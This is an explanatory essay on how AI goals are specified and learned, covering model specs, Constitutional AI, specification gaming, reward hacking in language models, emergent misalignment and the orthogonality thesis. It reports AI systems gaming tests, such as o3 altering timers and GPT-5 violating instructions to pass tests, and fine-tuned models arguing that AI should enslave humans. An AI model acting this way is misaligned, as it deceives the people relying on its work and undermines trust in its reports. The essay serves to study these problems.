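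OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four further updates. In September 2025 the company added rules for agents that act in the world, such as preferring reversible steps. In October it extended the guidance on mental health, and in December it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance written for models that did not yet reason before answering.

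### How a document enters training

A training procedure cannot optimise a document directly, so developers turn it into examples and scores. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in a 2022 paper, the model does much of this work itself:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it.
2. Training makes the model imitate the rewritten answers.
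3. A model compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training.

The method has changed since. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* states that the company now uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce many kinds of synthetic training data. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model on reasoning that refers to the relevant rules, then rewards its answers based on scores from a grading model that has access to those rules.

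In a simplified form, the objective in such training is

J(θ) = E[G(q, y, D)],

where D is the document and G the score that a grading model gives the answer. The formula is no longer than before, and D adds about a million bits. G adds far more, because the grader is a trained language model that must already be able to apply words like "harmful" and "respectful" to new cases. A document of 23,000 words can therefore stand in for a much longer specification, as long as the grader interprets it as its writers meant it.

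Training can also leave the document's text in the weights. Willison reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its prompt, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the description was used in training.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that the company's models do not fully match it. Training may lag behind an update, and no training covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents and reported compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. Because AI models also judged compliance, some of those gaps may be disagreements about what a statement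 requires.

Even a long document does not settle every case. Researchers at Anthropic wrote scenarios in which two stated values conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and found that models from different developers had different patterns of refusal. The models refused more often when a scenario involved a risk of child grooming, where the developers' values presumably agree.

### The boat that did not finish the race

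In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies the stated objective by means its designers did not want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, in a December 2016 post for OpenAI. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, and OpenAI used the score as the reward.

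The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Suppose a boat following the course can hit at most N targets before the race ends, while a boat that circles hits three targets every c seconds. After T seconds, the circling boat has hit about 3T/c targets, so it hits more targets than the other boat if T is greater than cN/3. A better learning algorithm would not help, because circling is then the better policy under this reward.

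A shorter and more accurate objective would have been to score 1 for winning the race and 0 otherwise. But an untrained agent steers almost at random and would hardly ever win, so nearly every attempt would score 0 and training could not distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The game's score gives feedback within seconds. Designers often choose a proxy because the real goal, though easy to state, is hard to learn from.

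### Larger agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested how an agent's capability affects its behavior when its reward is flawed. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, regulating blood sugar, and playing an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's network, the length of its training, and the precision of its actions and observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended one.

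In one traffic task, the intended goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to help cars merge onto a motorway. Larger ones learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the blocked cars stationary. In some tasks, performance on the intended goal fell suddenly once agents passed a certain level of capability, so the drop was hard to predict from weaker agents' results.

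These agents had no language and no knowledge of traffic beyond the simulation, so they could not infer what the designers meant. The study could therefore only measure how capability helps agents exploit a flawed reward.

### Inferring the intention and acting on it

Language models can often work out an intention from a few words. CSET wrote in 2021 that machine-learning systems would continue to obey the letter of their rules rather than the spirit unless better methods were found. Current models usually do better with ordinary requests. OpenAI says its Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering problems that need calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training without the advice. For tasks with an objective test of success, such as mathematics, the company accepts that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules.

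Newer models also follow the Model Spec better. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios meant to cover as much of the document as possible, and OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models. The comparison slightly favours recent models because it judges older models by recent policies. It also cannot separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of training, since OpenAI trained the newer models to follow the document.

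OpenAI doubts that a short goal such as "be helpful and safe" will ever be enough. It argues that people disagree about what the phrase requires, and that intelligence alone cannot settle a disagreement over values. The argument is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in defending its own rulebook. A model cannot infer an agreed meaning where none exists. A capable model might predict what OpenAI would decide, but only from evidence about OpenAI's decisions, such as the Model Spec. OpenAI also wants its models to follow instructions within limits, not to pursue the shortest statement of its purpose, benefiting humanity, on their own initiative.

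Tests from 2025 show that a model can recognise what the user wants and still exploit the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for instance, it altered the timer. On a larger set of mostly simpler software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that o3 cheated more often on the research tasks because it could see their scoring code. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it answered no every time.

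In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 did so in 76 per cent of attempts on one version. Stronger models generally cheated more, though the models also differed in training, so capability may not be the cause. Telling models to stop and report such conflicts sharply reduced the cheating. One extra sentence, which a person would have considered obvious, thus made the specification much more adequate.

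Greater capability seems to help when a model treats a short statement as a request and has learned to do what people mean, but it does harm when the statement is a score and training has rewarded whatever raised that score. A single model can go through both kinds of training, so its response to a new short instruction depends on which learned behavior the situation triggers.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

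Examples can also specify more than their authors intended. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results.

The researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. On similar requests, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. They also asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, such as praise for Nazis, dangerous advice or arguments that AI should enslave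 humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had selected the questions, so 20 per cent is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

Three control groups narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not show it when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

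The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. More capable models seem to generalise more broadly from the same examples, which helps only if they generalise in the way their trainers wanted.

### The narrow solution and the general one

The data could have taught the model to write insecure code and nothing else. Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why it learned more in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They used bad medical advice, which also produces broad misalignment, and forced a model to learn a narrow version by minimising

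error on the bad medical advice + λ · D_KL on other topics.

The second term measures how far the model's predictions on other topics have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets how much this counts. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice and stayed normal elsewhere. Without it, the same model became broadly misaligned. Both solutions therefore exist in one network, and the researchers compared them in two ways:

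- For efficiency, they scaled each solution's change to the model to the same size and measured the error on the training data. The general solution had the lower error at a given size.
- For stability, they added random noise to each change. The error of the narrow solution rose faster. When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow solution also drifted towards the general one.

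These results can be related to description length. Suppose that a change consists of d numbers of typical size s, and that the model still works if each is off by about σ. Storing the change then takes roughly

d · log₂(s/σ) bits.

The general solution needs a smaller s for the same error and tolerates a larger σ, and both differences should reduce the number of bits it takes. The argument is rough, and Soligo and colleagues did not measure bits, but it gives a definite sense in which the general solution is simpler for that network.

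The number of words needed to describe a behavior is a poor guide to how easily a model learns it. "Write insecure code" covers everything in Betley's examples. What GPT-4o learned takes longer to describe, because it writes insecure code, answers most other questions normally, turns malicious in a minority of answers, and does so more often when the requested format resembles code. For the medical data, "give bad advice" is even shorter than "give bad medical advice", so the shorter description happens to match the behavior that is easier for the network to learn. Ease of learning depends on how much the model has to change, given what it already contains, as with the 13 numbers that improved a model's arithmetic reasoning. The model may already have a general tendency to act like a villain, whereas training has to create a tendency to do so only in medical conversations.

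Several experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated kinds of harmful data act on the same few internal directions, which exist before training on that data starts. Removing these directions from the model's activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

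Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably produce broad misalignment, but training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. The form of the examples therefore matters as well as their subject.

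Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that ordinary changes to the training schedule did not lead to the narrow solution. They tried several schedules on risky financial advice, and no run fitted the data equally well with clearly less broad misalignment. But they also trained models on chemistry answers from a public forum, and even the most highly rated answers caused some misalignment. Part of the effect may therefore be that any further training weakens what a model learned in safety training, without the model adopting a villainous persona.

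The size of the effect is also in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length, and the quick fix disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which different judges gave the same answers substantially different misalignment scores. Soligo's comparison is less affected by this problem because it uses training error, not a judge's score. However, it does not show that the general solution would also be simpler in a model trained on different text.

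## The argument over whether simple goals and high capability are independent

The experiments with bad medical advice showed that networks learn some behaviours more easily than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) addressed a more basic question in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that a highly capable system could have any goal, including a very simple one. He named this claim the orthogonality thesis.

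By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would stand for a possible agent. His example goals can all be stated briefly, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complicated goals, because they take up memory. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither of these rules out a simple goal combined with high intelligence.

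A common objection is that a very intelligent system would work out what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom can answer this without denying that moral facts exist. An agent could plan superbly and still lack a faculty needed to grasp those facts, or have desires strong enough to override them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging his life around this preference.

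### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence* (2012). He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or five years to consult. Armstrong thus accepts that a goal's complexity can limit capability, but only when the goal is extremely complicated.

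Armstrong based his first argument on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which he assumed would work with any goal. A commenter pointed out that AIXI as defined maximises only a reward it receives through its senses. It has no fixed way of describing the outside world, so nobody can simply tell it to value paperclips instead of signals that paperclips exist. Armstrong accepted the correction.

Another of his arguments avoids AIXI. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions about the world accurately, including questions about what would happen if someone did this or that. A human-level AI with goal G could then use it as follows:

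1. Think of possible actions.
2. Ask the oracle what each would lead to.
3. Take the action whose outcome serves G best.

The combined system pursues G with superhuman foresight, and the oracle is the same whatever G is. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to explain why no such oracle could exist. Step 1 is the weak point because a human-level AI may never think of the best plans. It could ask the oracle to suggest some, but the oracle would then have to search for plans that suit G, so the argument needs a planner that works for any goal.

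One commenter suggested that the thesis could fail if, beyond some level, improving one's own intelligence requires philosophical ability, and that ability leads every agent to the same goal. Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough to rule this out, but nobody has given a reason to expect it either. The commenter still thought "very unlikely" was too strong.

### The strong form

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that an agent could exist that makes paperclips for their own sake, because a mind could work out how to make them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be unusually complicated or inefficient, and that the only difficulty it faces is finding actions that produce paperclips.

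The article supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens pay a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to earn the money without special difficulty, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could ask the same factual questions. The aliens might instead pay us to make a cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the whole universe, equal zero as often as possible. Nobody would know where to start. That goal also fits in one sentence, so a goal that is short to state can still be hopeless to pursue.

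The strong form has a counterpart in terms of program length. Suppose that a planner P accepts any program U that scores outcomes, and then looks for actions that lead to high scores. For an agent with goal U and the planning ability of P,

length of the shortest such agent ≤ length(U) + length(P) + c.

This is the earlier argument about checkers and search loops, except that the checker returns a score instead of a yes or no. A simple goal adds few bits to a capable planner and a complicated goal adds more, but the planner is the same in both cases.

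The inequality assumes that P exists and that U describes outcomes in terms P can use, which is where AIXI fell short. It also leaves out running time, and a planner that accepts any goal might be much slower than one built for a single goal.

In the comments on Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how efficient the agent has to be for the thesis to hold. For Yudkowsky, it was enough that a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent, and he was 99 per cent confident of the thesis. Christiano had in mind a stricter version, in which the gap in efficiency shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. He considered 99 per cent far too confident for either version.

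He suspected that complicated goals cost at least slightly more to pursue. If an agent gives only a billionth of its storage and internal communication to its goal, then the goal can guide only its larger decisions. To see how much a small handicap might matter, Christiano imagined two projects competing to take over the world. Their productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. If one of them is 5 per cent less productive on average, its chance of coming out ahead is

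Φ(−ln 1.05 / (√2 · ln 2)) ≈ 0.48,

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. The handicap would matter more over a longer contest, or with more competitors. It would disprove the strictest version of the thesis, but Christiano called the likely loss regrettable and far from catastrophic.

Another commenter on the article thought the thesis might be empty. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for trades that bring it back to where it started, so some preferences clearly interfere with capability. Defenders reply that such preferences do not count as goals. But if "goals" means whatever a powerful agent can want, the thesis is true by definition. Yudkowsky answered that the thesis can exclude circular preferences and still cover both a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI. That is enough for the question here, because maximising paperclips is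 a simple, consistent goal.

### Possible and likely combinations

Bostrom's claim is about which agents are possible. Because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated", some readers take the thesis to mean that we can learn nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. That is a much stronger claim, because two traits can be correlated even when almost any combination of them is possible, as age and income are among adults.

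Bostrom wrote that an AI with a goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. In a footnote, he added that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal its designers choose. If he is right about which kind of AI is easier to create, simple goals will be more common among AI systems than human-like ones, even though both are possible.

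Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asks in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* how a claim about possible minds could support a forecast. In the discussion below his essay, he borrows an analogy from Ben Garfinkel, another researcher: almost all ways of putting together a car would leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer very little from this about the cars people build.

A commenter replied that the range of possibilities is still evidence when we know little else. For example, we can be confident that the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy does not have Earth's continents, even though the only such planet we have mapped does. The better analogy depends on how much we know about how AI systems are made. In 2012 nobody knew how people would build highly capable AI. Today developers train models on human text and then on examples of the behavior they want, so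 the range of all possible minds is weaker evidence than it was.

Armstrong expected this and described a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which applies only while people don't know how AI will work. As they learn more, he wrote, the range of possible goals will narrow to the goals designers want and the particular ways they might fail.

### Building goals and capabilities together

Garfinkel accepts Bostrom's thesis but doubts what he calls the process orthogonality thesis, the further assumption that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are separate processes. If they were separate, someone could build a highly intelligent system first and add a simple goal at the end.

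Garfinkel's counterexamples are a thermostat, Deep Blue, OpenAI Five and the human brain. In an old-fashioned thermostat, one strip of metal bends with the temperature and switches the heating on and off, so nobody builds the ability to control temperature first and adds a goal afterwards. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement, and each training update could change both its skill and its goals. Evolution shaped the brain through mutations, which in his view do not divide neatly into those that affected ability and those that affected motives.

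Deep Blue is a less clear case. Ngo contrasts it with a plain tree search, whose only information about its goal is the score for each possible result. Reversing those scores would turn a program good at winning into one good at losing. Deep Blue also relied on thousands of hand-set patterns for judging positions, and Ngo thinks designers would have to change these for a different goal. Garfinkel suspects that adding a minus sign would still make Deep Blue fairly good at losing.

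Whether reversing the sign of Deep Blue's evaluation function would make it good at losing depends on the opponent. It would give away its pieces, which is enough to lose against someone who wants to win. Against someone who also wants to lose, it would need strong pieces to force the other side to checkmate it. The search would still work, but the reversed evaluation would favor giving those pieces away. A programmer could reuse part of Deep Blue for the new goal but would have to rewrite the rest.

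Ngo thinks the assumption is even less plausible for ordinary machine learning, where a system becomes intelligent by training on an objective. He writes that a system trained on a very simple task will never acquire complex skills. The limit depends on how demanding the task is, rather than on how long the objective takes to write down. AlphaZero's training formula would be just as long for tic-tac-toe as for chess, but a system trained only on tic-tac-toe would learn very little. The objective of predicting the next word fits on one line, but human text makes the task demanding.

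Ngo also describes training in which a model's abilities and goals might develop largely separately. A language model could acquire most of its ability from a huge body of text and most of its goals from later training. Emergent misalignment partly fits this description, since GPT-4o was already capable before a few thousand examples changed how it behaved on many topics. Alternatively, an agent that plans ahead could use a separately trained network to judge its plans, and developers might be able to replace that network. Replacing it would not be simple, however, because the new network would also have to understand the plans it judges.

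### The cost of switching goals

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge distinguishes the ability to design an agent for any goal from an agent's ability to change goals while it runs. An agent that can change goals could consist of three independent parts: a model of the world, a planner and a reward function. The planner uses the model to predict each plan's results, and the reward function ranks them. Replacing the reward function would change the agent's goal without changing the other parts.

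Planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computing time, so developers often train a network to choose good actions directly, much as the chess player without search stored the results of Stockfish's analysis. This is faster, but what the network stores may be useless for another goal. The network may also never learn facts that don't affect its reward. For example, a traffic controller rewarded only for the average speed of cars might not learn to detect how many people are in each one, and then it could not switch to reducing delays per passenger.

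Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off and neither people nor current AI systems are at that end. Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis had always been about which agents someone could design. One commenter was confused until they read a footnote that made this point, and Millidge agreed to move the footnote into the main text.

Even as an argument about the amount of computation needed, this does not obviously favour one goal over another. A network specialised for making paperclips should save as much computation as one specialised for an equally difficult goal. The saving would count against the strong form only if some goals allowed it and others of similar difficulty did not.

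According to Arbital, Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only goals about an agent's own sensory data, such as a reward signal, can remain stable in a powerful system, though this is not his main expectation. Such goals might be stable because the system can check its own training against them. If only these goals can remain stable, the thesis is false, but the excluded goals might be the ones people want an AI to have.

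### Pressure towards simpler goals

In another argument, which he sets out without endorsing it, Ngo suggests that high capability might actually lead to simple goals:

1. More intelligent systems represent the world in more compressed ways, as physicists replace many separate observations with a few laws.
2. A system also has to represent its goals, so these become more compressed too.
3. The simplest goals amount to filling the universe with copies of some small pattern.

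If this is right, highly capable agents would tend to have simple goals, though other combinations would remain possible.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. An agent that learns better physics may have to restate its goal in new terms, but it has no obvious reason to make the goal simpler. A theory can be rejected for a simpler one that explains the same observations, but this doesn't apply to goals because they don't explain anything. Ngo replies that people do not keep goals and beliefs fully apart. He says that wanting something can be much like having a deep-rooted belief that it would be good, and that he tries to simplify his moral views much as he does his other beliefs.

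Another objection is that more intelligent minds also represent more things, so each idea could become shorter while the whole collection grows. A mouse has no idea of calculus. A dog's goals seem more complicated than those of a single-celled organism, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people cannot understand. These examples come from evolved creatures, so they don't show what training would do to an AI, but they are a good reason to doubt that compression always leads to one simple goal.

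An agent might also simplify its goals on purpose. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of space to store and is very unlikely to affect any decision. For most goals, this would free very little space, since even Anthropic's long constitution for Claude is tiny compared with a large model's weights. Bostrom also expects agents to protect their goals from change in most circumstances, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones.

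### Goals whose concepts change

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the opposite view that intelligence leads every agent to the same goals. She argues that agents with limited computing power tend not to divide cleanly into values that can vary freely and beliefs that improve with intelligence. One reason she gives is that an agent has to express its goals using concepts that learning can change.

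Phlogiston is an extreme example. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released this substance, but later chemists found that it did not exist. An agent that wanted as much phlogiston as possible would have to give up its goal or reinterpret it. A commenter on Arbital raises the same problem for paperclips, asking whether an agent that learns static electricity can hold papers together would count a charged sheet as a paperclip.

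Defenders can reply that the agent translates its old goal into its new concepts as faithfully as possible. This reply works if one translation is clearly the best. If several are equally good, something besides the original goal has to decide between them, and then what the agent learns affects what it wants. This problem seems more likely to affect goals that involve friendship or fairness than the goal of calculating digits of pi. Taylor's argument therefore gives little reason to think high capability would rule out the simplest goals.

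A capable agent can also have a goal without being tidy inside. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all* (2023), Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, says he expects the first minds that people make to be a mess internally. But if an AI can force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, he thinks it will usually be reasonable to describe it as pursuing some objective. Garfinkel similarly uses "goal" for something it is useful to think of a system as trying to do.

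On this definition, a system's goal is a summary of its behaviour. The summary may be short only because it leaves out a lot, as "Stockfish tries to win" leaves out everything about how Stockfish plays. This makes it harder to say how simple a real system's goal is, particularly if the goal isn't stated anywhere in the system.

### Whether good values are complicated

Maximizing the number of paperclips is a simple goal that nobody wants an AI to pursue. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that a goal people would be happy with contains far more information. He imagines a machine that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her far away from the building. The machine does this by making the gas main explode, which throws her body out.

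You could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. Whatever conditions you add, you could think of another that is missing. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything people care about. Sorting had a milder version of this problem, and adding one more condition fixed it, but nobody knows how to complete the list for human values.

*Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts on the LessWrong forum, combines this with the claim that intelligence is fundamentally simple and good values are complicated. If so, people looking for capable systems might find them long before they found ones with good values.

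Whether intelligence is simpler than values depends on whether one measures the source of each or the result. The program that trains a model can be short, but a large trained model contains trillions of bits, and Legg's theorem also requires very general predictors to be complex. Human values also have a fairly compact source. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K2's weights. Its size limits how much information people can inherit genetically, and the rest comes from their surroundings. It is unfair to compare the short program that produces intelligence with fully formed human values instead of with their source.

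Defenders argue more convincingly that a system gets feedback on mistaken predictions but not, in the same way, on mistaken values. If it is wrong about gravity, it will soon get wrong answers. But it can be right about everything and get exactly what it wants while caring about the wrong thing. A general learning method might therefore become intelligent on its own, while information about good values would have to come from people.

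Language models do get a great deal of such information from people, since they learn from human text. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. For example, GPT-4 would not count throwing someone's body out of a burning building as a rescue. If so, developers can use a model's judgement instead of writing out human values from scratch, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they have a model grade answers against their documents.

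Let V be human values and M a trained model. In the notation used earlier for skills, K(V) may be very large while K(V | M), the number of extra bits needed to specify those values given the model, is small. A specification that relies on the model can then be short, just as `sorted(x)` is short because it relies on an existing sorting function.

The usual answer is that a system can understand a value without pursuing it, just as a con artist may know exactly what a victim wants without trying to provide it. A commenter on Ngo's essay observes that no mechanism common to all possible designs makes a system adopt the goals it can model. In a small example, OpenAI's o3 had often cheated on a kind of programming task, yet its output stated that users would not want it to cheat on such tasks. Yudkowsky has also replied that his story was about how much information a good goal contains, not about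 whether an AI could understand it.

This answer rebuts only part of Barnett's point. He argued that the model understands and also that people can use its judgements to train or check other systems, which used to look like a hard part of the problem. But training still has to make a system pursue V instead of something similar. Suppose that picking out "what people would want" takes 30 bits once M is available, and "what the grader will score highly" takes 20. If both fit the training examples equally well, a learner that halves a goal's weight for every extra bit would give the grader's score 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much weight. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the example illustrates that a short description of good values may not be enough if something worse has a shorter one.

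None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Arbital calls the thesis a key premise both for the hope that someone can build a friendly AI and for the worry that, if they try and fail, the AI will not turn out friendly anyway. If complicated values were incompatible with high capability, that hope would be unfounded.

### Arguing from the size of programs

Someone who is used to ordinary software might argue against the thesis from the size of programs:

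1. A system with a simple goal is itself simple.
2. A simple system cannot be highly capable.
3. Therefore no highly capable system has a simple goal.

Step 1 has to cover every system with a simple goal. Experience with software shows at most that a simple specification often has some simple implementation. It can also have large ones, as chess programs show. An agent in the real world can likewise have a simple goal and a large implementation, because how much it would benefit from knowing depends on the world, however short the goal is. For example, an agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible would benefit from knowing about metallurgy, markets and the people who might try to stop it.

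Step 2 is false if running time is unlimited, because a short program can search through every possibility. Step 2 is much more plausible if time is limited. Even if step 2 were true, the argument would fail without step 1.

Programmers' experience is better evidence about what people are likely to build. Someone who wants a list in order can write ten lines of code and stop, because a correctly sorted list cannot become more sorted. Similarly, a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without superintelligence. People who start with a simple goal will often build a simple system, which makes simple goals less common among highly capable systems than they would otherwise be.

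This reasoning applies to goals that a system can finish, but not to a goal like "as many paperclips as possible", where a more capable agent can always do better. Ngo says he could put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe because he can have limited goals, and he can easily imagine an AI that has them too. The commenter he was debating agreed that this is logically possible but saw no reason to expect it by default. Software gives Ngo's view some support, since most programs stop when they have done what someone asked. But most programs don't plan, so they are a poor guide to what a trained planner would do.

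An argument in the other direction is that a simple goal can go with high capability, as in large language models. Developers train them with an objective that fits on one line, and the resulting models are highly capable. This argument assumes that the training objective has become the model's own final goal.

That premise is doubtful. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people care about many other things and use contraception. Ngo describes the equivalent for AI, in which a trained system's motives differ from its training objective. A low prediction error during training does not show that a language model has the goal of producing predictable text. The network's size is irrelevant here, since a parameter count is a poor measure of what a network has learned. Language models do show that a network trained on a short objective can become capable.

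Even with the missing premise, the argument would cover only one simple goal, while Bostrom's thesis is about nearly all goals, including complicated ones. AlphaZero comes closer to a test, because its goal also guides its search during play. The same learning method produced strong players of chess, shogi and Go after people supplied each game's rules and adapted the network's inputs and outputs. The method did not depend on which result counted as a win. But these goals were all short, the rules stated them exactly, and none involved anything outside the board.
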